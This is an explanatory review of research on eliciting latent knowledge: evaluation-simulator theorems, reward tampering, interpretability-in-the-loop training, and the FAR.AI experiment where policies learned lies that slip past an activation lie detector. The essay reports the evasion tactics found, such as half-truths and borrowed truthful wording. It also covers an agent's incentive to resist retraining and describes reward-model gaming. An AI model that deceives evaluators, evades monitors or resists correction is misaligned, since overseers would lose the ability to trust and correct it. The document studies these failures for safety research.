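The proof compares two possible goals. One rewards the answer most likely to be true, and the other rewards the answer the evaluator would give. The evaluator is never wrong on S, so the same answers get the maximum reward under both goals there. A simulator, an agent that pursues the evaluator's approval everywhere, is therefore also optimal for truth on S, which makes it one of the robustly capable agents that the strategy might produce. The two goals can require different answers outside S. For example, if the engineer wrongly believes a program is correct,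 the honest agent answers "incorrect" and the simulator answers "correct".

More training data from S would not help, because both agents would score perfectly on that too. Training several models and keeping the one with the highest reward would not help either. Friedl and colleagues call the simulator's failure *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the simulator is still highly capable outside S but uses its abilities for the wrong goal.

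The two reporters tied in the SmartVault too, but here the tie doesn't depend on a Bayes net inside the predictor or on a human evaluator. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so the problem arises even when nobody has to translate between an AI's concepts and a human's.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes in training, and distinguishes random mistakes from those the agent can learn to predict. A mistake is *learnable* if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the agent can tell from a program's style that there is a 90% chance it contains a bug and an 80% chance the engineer will pass it anyway. Answering "correct" then earns an average reward of 0.8, while the honest answer earns 0.2. If the engineer instead mislabels a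 random tenth of all programs, then on any program the agent is sure about, honesty earns 0.9 on average and lying earns 0.1.

If the mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, whether or not the strategy is indifferent. A low overall error rate doesn't prevent this if the errors cluster. If the misleading programs make up 1% of the training set and the engineer is reliable on the rest, lying about them raises the agent's total reward by only about 0.6%. A robustly capable agent will lie for that gain, though an ordinary training run might end before the model finds it.

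### Certainty and likelihood

How much the main theorem should worry developers depends largely on the premise of indifference, which describes what they don't know about their own algorithm. If they could show that the algorithm favours honest agents over equally capable simulators, the theorem would not apply. The abstract omits this premise and claims, more broadly, that no feedback strategy based only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. The proof establishes that training could fully reward a simulator, but only assumes that training might select one.

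The theorem also gives no probabilities. A strategy that produced an honest agent in 999 of 1,000 runs would still fall short of certainty. In an earlier LessWrong discussion of *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a commenter asked what rules out a simple hopeful story in which developers usually succeed in rewarding honesty and the AI learns to connect its knowledge of the world to its answers. The commenter expected the reply that a solution to ELK should work in the worst case. That is a reasonable demand for a proof, but it doesn't make the hopeful story unlikely.

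Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, give some reasons to think training favors honest answers. Neural networks tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels also corrects some of the errors in them. If a model already has a clear concept of truth, "give the true answer" may be the simplest rule that fits the feedback. They expect these tendencies to help less against systematic errors, such as a rater's preference for agreement, because a simple bad rule then fits much of the feedback.

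In the experiment, a language model saw one-digit sums with a user's proposed answer and had to say whether the answer was right. When it was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward that varied between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing. In the method under test, the prompt also described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, which the model had never encountered. Models trained with the descriptions agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without them.

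The average obscures differences between runs. Harris and colleagues ran the training nine times, changing only the random seed. Six runs learned to follow the descriptions, and three stayed about as sycophantic as the model was before training. This shows that the same feedback can lead to very different behaviour under a stricter evaluator. However, the three sycophantic runs are not examples of the theorem's simulator, which earns full marks in training.

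A month after Friedl and colleagues published the theorem, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) made an argument about likelihood in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their paper does not cite the theorem, though Ward is an author of both papers. It proposes a "Scientist AI" whose predictor is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed collection of statements that separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Developers then ask it whether X is true, not what people would say about X.

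For most claims X, nobody has verified X, so "X is true" enters training only as a possible explanation of why people claimed X. Bengio and colleagues assume that training will tend to select factual explanations because one fact can explain many people's claims, and they acknowledge that this needs empirical testing. The theorem does not apply directly because no evaluator marks the answers, but a similar ambiguity remains, since the predictor could come to use "X is true" to mean "a well-informed person would say X".

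Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly mitigates the ELK problem. Their safety argument tries to limit the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group randomly initialised predictors by training loss and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of a group. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and seriously harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

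They stress that the errors may not be independent and that the bound doesn't assume they are. An evaluation simulator would be an especially hard case because all its errors come from one rule, "answer as the evaluator would". If the evaluators would have judged all 10,000 replies safe, so would the simulator. The argument then depends on how often training arrives at that rule, which the theorem leaves open.

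### Looking inside the model

The theorem covers only strategies that depend on behaviour. The records the algorithm learns from include the agent's policy, the developers' observations and the reward, but not the agent's activations. Friedl and colleagues explain that developers usually lack precise, interpretable access to an AI's beliefs. With such access, developers could reward answers that match the AI's beliefs, and a simulator would lose reward wherever its own belief differed from the evaluator's opinion.

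Friedl and colleagues offer no such method, but they suggest that future work could use interpretability to provide feedback and test elicitation methods on models with hidden knowledge. They cite *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), which introduced 12 datasets and a set of models fine-tuned to make systematic errors. Researchers can use these to look for patterns in a model's activations that match the truth even when its answers are wrong.

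Finding such a pattern without labels avoids the evaluator's mistakes but leaves a similar ambiguity. Contrast-consistent search looks for a feature that is consistent in the way knowledge should be. For instance, if the feature marks a statement as true, it should mark the statement's negation as false. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the same condition. In its experiments, unsupervised methods sometimes found a prominent feature other than knowledge.

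### When a reporter supplies the reward

Applying the theorem to a reporter is an inference beyond what Friedl and colleagues prove. The theorem restricts the feedback, not what the agent can observe, so reading activations does not exempt a reporter from it. Activations are the reporter's input, just as measurements are the weather AI's input. If developers trained the reporter by comparing its answers with their own labels, the reporter is the agent in the theorem, and it may have learned to predict the developers' opinion.

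Suppose a policy writes programs and is rewarded when this reporter says they contain no bugs. The policy is then rewarded for flawed programs that evaluators would wrongly believe are correct, just as a plan with a perfect fake is rewarded in the SmartVault. If programs with unnoticeable flaws are easier to write than correct ones, training favours them.

A small probe may be less vulnerable than this suggests. It is too simple to simulate an engineer, so it can predict the engineer's opinion only if the model already represents that opinion in a form the probe can read. A language model trained on human writing may well represent both what is true and what people tend to think. Developers could find out which of these a probe follows by testing it on questions they know evaluators would get wrong, and whose true answers they know from another source.

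The result on learnable mistakes suggests a further problem when the reporter is the evaluator and the policy is the agent. Suppose the policy earns 1 whenever its answer agrees with a reporter attached to a frozen copy of the policy. If the reporter makes predictable errors on some type of question, every policy with the highest possible reward repeats those errors, even when it has better information. Choosing the policy with the highest reward would then select against honesty, and developers would need a held-out check to notice.

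This argument applies better to a policy that only answers questions than to one that runs a vault, because the theorem on learnable mistakes assumes that the agent's decision affects only its reward. The theorem also assumes that the reporter's verdicts stay fixed while the policy trains. If the reporter reads the beliefs of the agent being trained, the reward depends on those beliefs, and the agent may be able to gain by changing them.

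## Rewards computed from an agent's own beliefs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows when an agent would gain by corrupting its own beliefs and describes a design under which it would not.

### Fake diamonds on the lens

The running example is a small grid on which an agent can push diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby squares. The reward function, a program that turns observations into a number, counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. But the agent can visit a square that adds a fake diamond to its view, as if someone had taped a picture to the camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling all four visible squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

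Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. A standard reinforcement learning agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with its view. The incentive is weaker if the agent navigates by the same camera that its reward function uses, since the fake diamonds also hide things it needs to see, and stronger if the reward function has a separate camera.

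In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from what the agent believes instead of from what the camera shows. An agent that plans ahead needs a predictive model. The model's *belief state*, B, summarises the past actions and observations that help predict what the agent will see next. B might be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward is R(B), where R combines a reporter with a rule for scoring its answers.

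This helps because the belief state accounts for the agent's own actions. In the grid, trying to add a fifth fake picture removes all of them and clears the view. To predict what the agent will then see, a model has to track where the real diamonds are, even while the fake ones cover the lens. An agent with such a model gains nothing by covering its lens, provided R reads the positions of the real diamonds.

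The agent might instead tamper with the predictive model, for instance by rewriting it so that its belief states show diamonds everywhere. Whether the agent has an incentive to do this depends on which model evaluates the plan. In the design that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent works out which belief states its *current* model would reach under each plan, scores them with its current reward function, and picks the plan with the highest total. The current model predicts that rewriting it would not move any diamonds, so the plan gets no reward.

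They prove a version of this with causal influence diagrams, which Friedl and colleagues later used for their theorem. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that variable, to its reward. If the agent plans as though its current model will choose all its future actions, no such chain passes through the future model, so the agent has no instrumental goal to influence it. The proof assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

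The result changes if the agent considers that its later self may act on a different model. That later self might pursue something else, so the agent may then have an instrumental goal to preserve its current model. Such an agent has no reason to deceive itself, but it may have a reason to resist retraining, even if this would make its beliefs more accurate.

A new model can change what the agent pursues by storing the same belief differently. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function rewards a high first number, switching models makes it reward the opposite belief, although nothing in the world has changed. Tampering could cause the switch, but so could further training.

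Even when the agent leaves its model alone, the design works only if the reward function interprets belief states correctly. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can "game" the reward by entering belief states that the reward function misinterprets. This is the familiar problem of an agent exploiting a reporter's errors. They do rule out an incentive to make the errors worse by scrambling the beliefs, so the belief states remain interpretable "at least in principle".

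The belief state also has to contain the relevant fact. It can't hold more information than the agent's past actions and observations provide, and the model, like the SmartVault's predictor, may not track facts that no future observation could reveal. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when it is clear that it has finished the task, which gives the agent a reason to collect evidence.

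All of this concerns an agent that compares plans using an explicit model of the world. Most language models have no separate world model and do not evaluate their current reward function before they answer. The training algorithm that adjusts their weights can still push them towards a misleading internal state, even if the model never plans to reach it.

### Two terms in the gradient

Suppose a policy with weights θ gives answer y to question x with probability π_θ(y | x). While it does so, its activations are h_θ(x, y), and a reporter turns them into a reward r(h). Training tries to maximise the average reward:

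J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y | x) · r(h_θ(x, y)), summed over all answers y

The weights appear twice, once in the probabilities and once in the activations. The *gradient* of J, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest, therefore has two terms:

∇J = Σ r(h) · ∇π_θ(y | x) + Σ π_θ(y | x) · r′(h) · ∇h_θ(x, y)

The first term makes the policy more likely to give answers with high rewards. The second changes the policy's activations so that the reporter scores the same answers higher.

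The reward that Cundy and Gleave used (2 for a missed lie, 1 for the truth, −1 for a caught lie) shows how these terms interact. Let p be the share of answers that are lies and d the share of lies that the detector flags. The average reward is

J = 1 + p(1 − 3d)

If the detector catches 90% of lies, lying less often raises the policy's reward, so training makes the policy more honest. But as long as the policy still tells some lies, making them harder to detect raises the reward too. If the policy stops lying before the detection rate falls below one third, there is no further gain from hiding lies. If the detection rate falls below one third first, lying earns more reward than honesty, and the policy starts to lie more often again.

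The table shows what happens if training can adjust p and d freely, each at a speed proportional to its effect on the reward. In every row, the detector initially catches 90% of lies.

| Lies at the start | How easily d changes, compared with p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Not at all (frozen copy) | Lying stops, and the detector would still catch 90% |
| 50% | Equally easily | Lying stops, but the detector would now catch only 60% |
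| 60% | Equally easily | Lying falls to about 20%, then rises to 100% |
| 10% | 100 times as easily | Lying falls to about 8%, then rises to 100% |

In the last two rows, someone who stopped training early would see lying decrease and might conclude that the method worked. A real network can't adjust these two quantities independently. Changing how it represents lies may damage other things it does with the same activations, which would slow the fall in d. So the table doesn't predict how often evasion will happen, but it shows that a policy is more dangerous to start from if it already lies often or if its representations change easily.

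If the copy is frozen, changing θ does not affect h for a given question and answer, so the second term is zero and only the first remains.

Policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, omits the second term even when the reporter reads the live network. The algorithm samples an answer, records the reward as a number, and uses it to make the answer more or less likely. It never calculates how the reward would change if the activations were slightly different.

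This removes the direct pressure on the representations but doesn't guarantee that the reporter stays accurate. If one way of phrasing a false answer leaves the network in a state that the reporter classifies as honest, training reinforces that phrasing. A language model also has some influence over its own internal state through its choice of words, because the words it has written affect its later activations.

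The same weights also produce the answers and the activations, so each update that makes an answer more likely will usually shift the activations a little, as will training on unrelated tasks. Training doesn't push these shifts towards fooling the reporter, but it doesn't keep the reporter accurate either. Over a long run, the shifts could gradually have the same effect as the sudden switch from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). If the detector's catch rate drifts below one third, the first term starts to reward lying.

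Developers can also bring the second term back by accident when they train several models and keep the one with the highest reward. Suppose one model never lies and earns 1 on average. Another lies half the time, but its activations have drifted so that the detector catches only 20% of its lies, and it earns 1.2. By keeping the second model, the developers select for evasion, even though no algorithm pushed its activations towards it.

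In experiments, models trained against monitors that read their activations have learned to evade some of those monitors.

### When the reporter shares the predictor's weights

Training the reporter can also change the predictor it reads. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues consider what happens when the two share weights. The predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, because people affect what it predicts. A reporter that imitates human judgement could reuse that model, and Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together.

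This weakens the case for penalising complicated reporters. Suppose a direct translator takes a million parameters, and a human simulator needs a model of human reasoning that takes a hundred million. If the reporter has to include everything it uses, the penalty favours the translator. But if the predictor already contains the model of human reasoning, and the simulator can connect to it with only ten thousand parameters, the penalty favours the simulator, which is now a hundred times smaller than the translator.

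Christiano and colleagues nevertheless treat this as a side issue. Even if developers found a way to stop the reporter from using the predictor's knowledge of people, the reporter could learn to simulate people on its own, and that might still be simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge. They think it makes more sense to work on this second case, which is probably harder and can arise even if the predictor contains no model of people.

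They also ask whether sharing could help, and one of their proposals favours reporters that help compress the predictor, meaning that they allow a shorter description of it. The proposal fails if the predictor is very simple compared with the translator, since there is little to compress. A predictor that contains people and all their sensors can't be that simple, but a human simulator describes how people answer questions just as fully as a translator does, and it is simpler. The translator would have to make up the difference by compressing the rest of the predictor, so the problem is roughly the same as before.

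Training the predictor and reporter together can create another pressure towards reporting human opinion, separate from the policy's reward. When the reporter's answer differs from a human label, the correction changes the weights it shares with the predictor as well as its own. If people labelled some examples wrongly, those corrections may make human opinion easier to read from the network and the truth harder. Developers can avoid this by training the predictor first, then freezing it before fitting the reporter. The reporter may still learn to read off human opinion, but its training can't change the predictor to make that easier.

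### Beliefs that reward cannot rewrite

A frozen copy stops learning, so a policy that keeps improving may come to understand things the copy doesn't, and the reporter can't read those things from the copy. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests a way for beliefs to keep changing without the reward changing them directly.

His interest in reading internal states comes from a worry about reward functions that ignore them. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on the AI's visible behaviour and the state of the world. He argues that under such a function, the AI can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying, and that training will eventually teach it to avoid getting caught. A reward function that also read the AI's thoughts could in principle distinguish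 lying from getting caught lying.

Byrnes considers the standard objection to such rewards completely right about large language models. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 argument that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. He makes an exception for a system that keeps its beliefs and desires in separate parts and trains them in different ways.

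A simple version has a world-model that produces a belief state b, and a list of weights w that represents desires. The value of a thought or plan is

V = w · b

The world-model changes only to reduce its errors in predicting what the system will observe next, while the desires change in response to the reward, and the reward function can read b. If the reader finds signs in b that a plan is deceptive, the reward falls and training lowers the value of similar plans. This correction changes w and not the world-model, so, as Byrnes argues, it can't teach the world-model to represent deception in a less recognisable form.

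In this design, reward updates never change the weights that produce the world-model's representations, so the reward can't shift those representations even as a side effect, as it can in ordinary policy-gradient training of a language model. The world-model also keeps learning, unlike a frozen copy. But learning to predict may change how it encodes a belief, as in the example from Everitt and colleagues, so the reporter has to keep up with those changes.

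In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes illustrates the separation between desires and beliefs with a wallet. Someone who would love to find their wallet full of cash opens it, sees that it isn't, and believes what they see. If desires could directly rewrite beliefs, people might spend all day opening their wallets, expecting each time to find a fortune. They don't, which Byrnes takes as a sign that the brain has effective but incomplete protection against wishful thinking.

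He thinks the brain also contains the other half of the design, a reward computed from beliefs. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is too far away to see or hear, so he concludes that something in the brain must respond to the belief itself.

*Reward Function Design* explains how this might work with a simpler case. Evolution could equip the brain to detect a big spider in plain view, but not to detect when someone merely has reason to believe a spider is nearby. If only the sight of the spider produced a negative reward, people would learn to avoid that reward by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that a small predictor in the brain learns which thoughts occur when a spider is visible. When a person later thinks of an unseen spider close by, the thoughts are similar, so the predictor triggers a real negative reward.

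This small predictor resembles a reporter that learns from easy cases and has to generalise to hard ones, and it raises the same ambiguity. Because it learns from the sight of spiders, it could learn to detect the belief that a spider is near, or only the belief that one is about to come into view. The two coincide whenever the spider is visible. People do worry about spiders they don't expect to see, which suggests that the brain learns at least partly to detect the first belief, but this doesn't show that an artificial reporter would do the same.

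The account of the brain is also uncertain. One commenter on the proposal found it plausible that the brain reads the contents of its model and rewards them in spatial tasks, such as moving an object, but doubted that any such system exists for something as complicated as caring about another person's state of mind. If the commenter is right, compassion works in some other way and does not support the design.

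Byrnes's defence applies only if the system has separate parts for beliefs and desires, and the reward does not train the part that the reader reads. Language models lack this separation, which he calls a huge difference between them and brains. He thinks that straightforward training of language models on internal readings is "almost definitely a very bad idea". He would make an exception if interpretability became thorough enough that no problematic thoughts could go undetected, but he considers that a long shot.

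He places no condition on the reader. It could be a linear probe, or a team of researchers who pause the model after every step, study its activations for a week and score it for scheming from 0 to 10. The team would be far too slow in practice, but the argument would still apply, because it concerns which parts of the system the score is allowed to change.

Another commenter suggested trying something similar in existing networks with *gradient routing*, a technique that limits which weights a particular training signal can change. Developers would apply the reader's signal only to the weights responsible for desires. The commenter was unsure whether such weights exist, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable, and also asked whether any version of this would avoid optimising against the reader "through a more circuitous route".

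### Indirect routes to the reader

The reward can create pressure against the reader by influencing which plans the system chooses. Byrnes added a footnote on 13 February 2026 to correct his claim that it creates no such pressure. He imagines a world-model that already contains two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the reader's alarm. If the system happens to try the other plan, the higher reward makes it more likely to do so again. It might also find a plan that avoids the alarm some of the time and improve on it step by step.

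This is the first term of the gradient, and separating beliefs from desires does not remove it. Byrnes replies that the design is still much less obviously doomed than training a language model this way. The reward can favour an undetectable plan that already exists among the system's beliefs, but it can't directly create one, because only prediction shapes those beliefs.

A system's desires can also affect its beliefs by influencing which observations its world-model learns from. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes imagines wanting to believe sincerely that socialists tend to be violent. He can't simply decide to believe it, but he can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories and avoid thinking about how he chose them. He then comes to believe it, although his world-model only ever learns to predict what he reads.

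An ideal reasoner would be harder to fool, because it would take into account how it had chosen the stories. Its present belief equals the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the diamond is safe, it cannot expect to raise that figure by choosing what to look at. If its reward were proportional to its confidence, it would therefore expect to gain nothing from choosing its evidence selectively.

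A reward with a threshold is different. Suppose the agent earns 1 if it ends up at least 50% confident that the diamond is safe, and 0 otherwise. The diamond is there 40% of the time, so if the agent opens the vault and looks, it earns the reward 40% of the time. It could instead use a poor sensor that always signals "safe" when the diamond is there, but also does so two thirds of the time when it isn't. The sensor then signals "safe" 80% of the time, and each time leaves the agent exactly 50% confident. This doubles the agent's average reward without protecting the diamond any better, though its beliefs are correct given what it has observed.

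Raising the threshold nearly removes this gain. If the agent has to be 99% confident, the best possible choice of sensor earns the reward 40.4% of the time, compared with 40% for looking properly. This supports the suggestion by Everitt and colleagues to reward the agent only when it has clearly finished the task. But the calculation assumes an ideal reasoner. A neural network that doesn't fully correct for the way it selected its evidence could reach 99% confidence in something false, as Byrnes does in his example about the news.

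A third commenter asked whether the brain's reader might be very robust, since an accurate model of other people's feelings is useful for so much else. Byrnes replied that he doesn't think it is very robust even in people, and that he would expect it to be hopeless without the separation. An accurate model also wouldn't help, because if a system learned to avoid the reader, its beliefs about other people could stay accurate but no longer trigger the reward.

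His example is his own conjecture about many autistic adults. He thinks some innate social reactions, such as the response to eye contact, are so strong for them that they learn from early childhood to direct their attention in ways that avoid triggering these reactions. They may then understand perfectly well that someone is angry without having the immediate reaction other people have. On his account, the belief remains but its connection to the reward weakens. He calls the example possibly controversial and points to others.

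People may also trigger the reader without changing anything in the world. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that people feel a faint version of the pleasure of approval when they imagine a friend admiring them. This takes only a slight shift of attention, and he wouldn't be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day. The reader responds to the imagined approval, so they don't need to believe the approval is real. Similarly, if an artificial reader couldn't distinguish imagining that a diamond is safe from believing that it is, a system could earn reward just by thinking about safe diamonds.

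Another suggestion in the comments was to refit the probe at every training step, using examples in which the model tells the truth and examples in which it lies. Training would also take into account how the probe itself would change. A small shift in the model's representations would then not evade the probe, because the probe would move with it. The commenter acknowledged that this would fail if the model came to encode the difference between truth and lies in a form that no linear probe can read, but doubted that training would often push it that far. The method also needs examples whose truth the developers already know, so it doesn't show that the probe works on lies nobody can check.

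Byrnes claims that the separation is worth studying because it avoids the most obvious way for training to defeat its own reader. He doesn't claim that it would make a powerful AI safe, and he accepts that the approach may not work at all. He thinks the indirect routes help explain why human compassion, which looks dependable in theory, often fails in practice.

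## Lie detectors in preference training: the FAR.AI experiment

Even if training can't change the activations that a detector reads, it can still reward lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave, of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested whether language models learn to tell such lies. They used a lie detector to help label training data, trained models on the labels, and checked whether the models had become honest or only harder to catch. Some became honest, while others lied in more than 85% of their answers. The outcome depended mainly on how many lies the detector caught, whether the model could try out its own answers during training, and how strongly a KL penalty kept it close to an honest reference model.

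### Labels from a detector

The experiment imitates a developer with two kinds of labellers. Cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice that it's a lie. Expensive labellers do notice, but the developer can't afford to have them review every answer. So the developer has them check a small sample, trains a lie detector on the results, and then sends them only the answers that the detector flags. The cheap labellers judge the rest. Cundy and Gleave call this procedure SOLiD, short for "scalable oversight via lie detector". They point out that a developer who gives the usual labellers a deception alarm is using the same procedure.

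For the experiment, the FAR.AI researchers needed answers they already knew to be true or false. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash write about 65,000 scenarios, a dataset they named DolusChat. Each scenario comes with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the information in the assistant's instructions. In one scenario, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

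Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The detector is a logistic-regression probe that reads activations from the model's middle layer at the end of an answer. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the dataset to build it and another 5% for the final evaluation, which left 58,500 pairs for preference training. They varied the true positive rate by moving the detector's threshold. The detector caught about 68% of lies when the threshold was set to flag 0.1% of honest answers, and about 91% when it was set to flag 1%. Catching more than 99% of lies required flagging over 10% of honest answers.

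A formula took the place of the human labellers. It starts from the rewards described earlier: 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it catches. The label then prefers the lie with probability

P(lie preferred) = e^(R_lie) / (e^(R_lie) + e^(R_truth))

This gives 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a caught one. Cundy and Gleave report the second figure as 5%, but that doesn't follow from their formula. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a follow-up by a larger FAR.AI team that includes both of them, uses the same rewards and reports 12%.

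Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, which produced the reference model. Training then continued with one of two algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is off-policy and trains the model directly on the fixed pairs. GRPO is an on-policy reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a *reward model*, a separate network first trained on the labelled pairs to score new answers. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

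The detector reads a frozen copy of the original model and is used in training only to help produce the labels. A policy can therefore increase its reward only by writing different answers. When Cundy and Gleave tested the trained policies, they again ran the answers through the original model to get the detector's scores. Their results cover lies that evade a fixed detector, but do not show what would happen if training could also change the representations the detector reads.

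### Why a developer might accept the risk

Cundy and Gleave accept that the incentive to lie remains, but they study the procedure because they expect developers to use something similar to save money.

One of Cundy and Gleave's calculations shows why a developer might use a lie detector. In it, a tenth of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector trained on only 300 examples of lying catches 80% of the lies and flags 5% of the honest answers. Finding the 300 lies takes about 3,000 expensive labels, and reviewing the flagged answers takes another 15,000. If the developer instead spent all 18,000 labels on random spot checks, they would catch 15% of the lies. By Cundy and Gleave's formula, the average lie would earn 1.55 points with spot checks, which is more than the truth earns, and −0.4 with the detector.

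The advantage is smaller when lies are common. In the main dataset, half of all answers are lies, and Cundy and Gleave find that the same number of random checks would also be enough to reward honesty more than lying. The calculation also assumes that the policy doesn't adapt to the detector, which they examine in their training experiments.

### Lies that the detector misses

GRPO produced mostly honest policies when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies. When the true positive rate fell below roughly 70 to 75%, the share of deceptive answers rose sharply to over 85%. An appendix puts this threshold nearer 60%, so its exact value is uncertain. DPO's policies also lied more as the detector got weaker, but the increase was gradual, and the share of deceptive answers stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates.

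Cundy and Gleave used GPT-4o to label which of the new answers were deceptive. Its labels matched human labels on 91 of 100 answers, and they later decided that three of the nine mismatches were their own mistakes. Errors at that rate matter when comparing small differences, but they can't explain a jump from mostly honest to mostly deceptive.

The jump is surprising because, as calculated earlier, a typical lie earns 2 − 3p points on average against a detector that catches a share p of lies, so it scores higher than the truth only if p is below one third. The reward model is trained on the labels, not these points, but the labels give a similar threshold. The lie is labeled as preferred in about 0.73 − 0.61p of the pairs, so the truth is preferred in most pairs once p is above 38%. A policy that told typical lies would therefore do better to tell the truth in every experiment where the detector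 caught at least half of the lies.

The table compares these averages with the behaviour of three policies that Cundy and Gleave examined closely.

| Lies the detector catches | Training | Average reward for a typical lie | Pairs in which the label prefers the lie | Lies the policy told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | GRPO | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| 82% | DPO | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |
| 95% | GRPO | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |

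The policy in the top row almost always lied, although a typical lie earned far less than the truth. If the detector had caught 57% of its lies, the policy would have averaged about 0.34 points per answer under the labelling rule, compared with 1 for an honest policy. But nearly all its answers scored below the detector's threshold, so it averaged close to 1.9. This strongly suggests that the policy learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector misses, rather than just telling the usual lies more often.

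In one scenario Cundy and Gleave examined in detail, an AI running a virtual museum has fabricated a display about a company's environmental achievements, and a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified them. The detector gave the lie in the dataset a score above 0.999. Cundy and Gleave also sampled answers to the same question from a GRPO policy. One answer admitted that nobody had verified the claims but attributed them to the company's own goals, which the company wasn't actually pursuing. It scored about 0.000002. Another claimed outright that the data was verified, and scored 0.12.

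They also tried to fool the detector by hand. It still caught the lie in slang, in Russian and in rhyme, and it gave a very low score to a version of the lie with a few words changed to make it true. But a false answer that borrowed vocabulary common in the dataset's truthful answers scored only 0.07. The detector apparently responds mostly to whether an answer is true and partly to how it is worded, so lies with the right wording can get past it. This is a manual analysis of a single scenario, so it can't show how much of the policies' success came from wording and how much from half-truths.

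### What the reward model fails to learn

A detector that catches 95% of lies misses about 2,900 of the 58,500 in the preference data, and the labels rank these missed lies above the truth 73% of the time. A policy that told only lies the detector misses would earn nearly twice as much reward under the labelling rule as an honest one. Yet the GRPO policy trained with this detector lied in only 8% of its answers.

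One reason is that GRPO's reward comes from the reward model, which has to learn from examples which lies the detector misses. A better detector leaves fewer examples of missed lies. To measure this effect, Cundy and Gleave trained a second kind of reward model on the exact rewards of 2, 1 and −1 instead of the noisy preferences. They then measured the share of missed lies to which it gave a reward close to 2. That share was about 70% when the detector's true positive rate was about 60%, 55% at a rate of 70%, 35% at 88%, and almost zero near 100%.

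This doesn't fully explain the result. As the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that the reward model recognised rose by a little over half, while the policy's rate of deception rose from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the first change alone could cause the second. On-policy training might amplify a small advantage, because rewarding a lie makes similar lies more frequent, so more of them get rewarded. Their experiments don't isolate this effect.

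Policies are therefore honest at high true positive rates partly because the reward model doesn't learn everything in the labels. The labels still favour some lies over the truth, but the reward model passes little of that preference on to the policy. A better reward model would pass on more of it, as the second kind did. Policies trained with that kind became honest only when the detector caught more than about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. If reward models improve, developers may need better detectors to get the same result.

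### Exploration and the KL penalty

DPO and GRPO started from the same labelled pairs, so Cundy and Gleave attribute the large difference in their results to the algorithms. GRPO compares several of the policy's own answers to the same question, so the policy can learn which lies succeed. DPO uses only one pair of answers to each question, both written by other models, which makes it much harder for the policy to learn which features get a lie past the detector.

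The numbers fit this account fairly well. A model that had learned only how often the labels prefer lies would lie in 23% of its answers with a detector that catches 82% of lies, and the DPO policy lied in 15%. The GRPO policy trained with the weakest detector in the table lied in 93% of its answers, far above the 38% of pairs in which the labels preferred the lie. The DPO policy seems to have been mostly honest because it never found the lies with the highest reward, so its honesty is not evidence that the incentive to deceive had gone.

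Cundy and Gleave also tested the effect of the KL penalty on GRPO, using two detectors. With the one that caught about 68% of lies, a stronger penalty made the policy much more honest. With the penalty's strength, β, below 0.05, about 90% of the policy's answers were lies that the detector missed. At 0.001, the answers degenerated into a single template with only the topic changed, while at the default of 0.1 they were varied and fluent.

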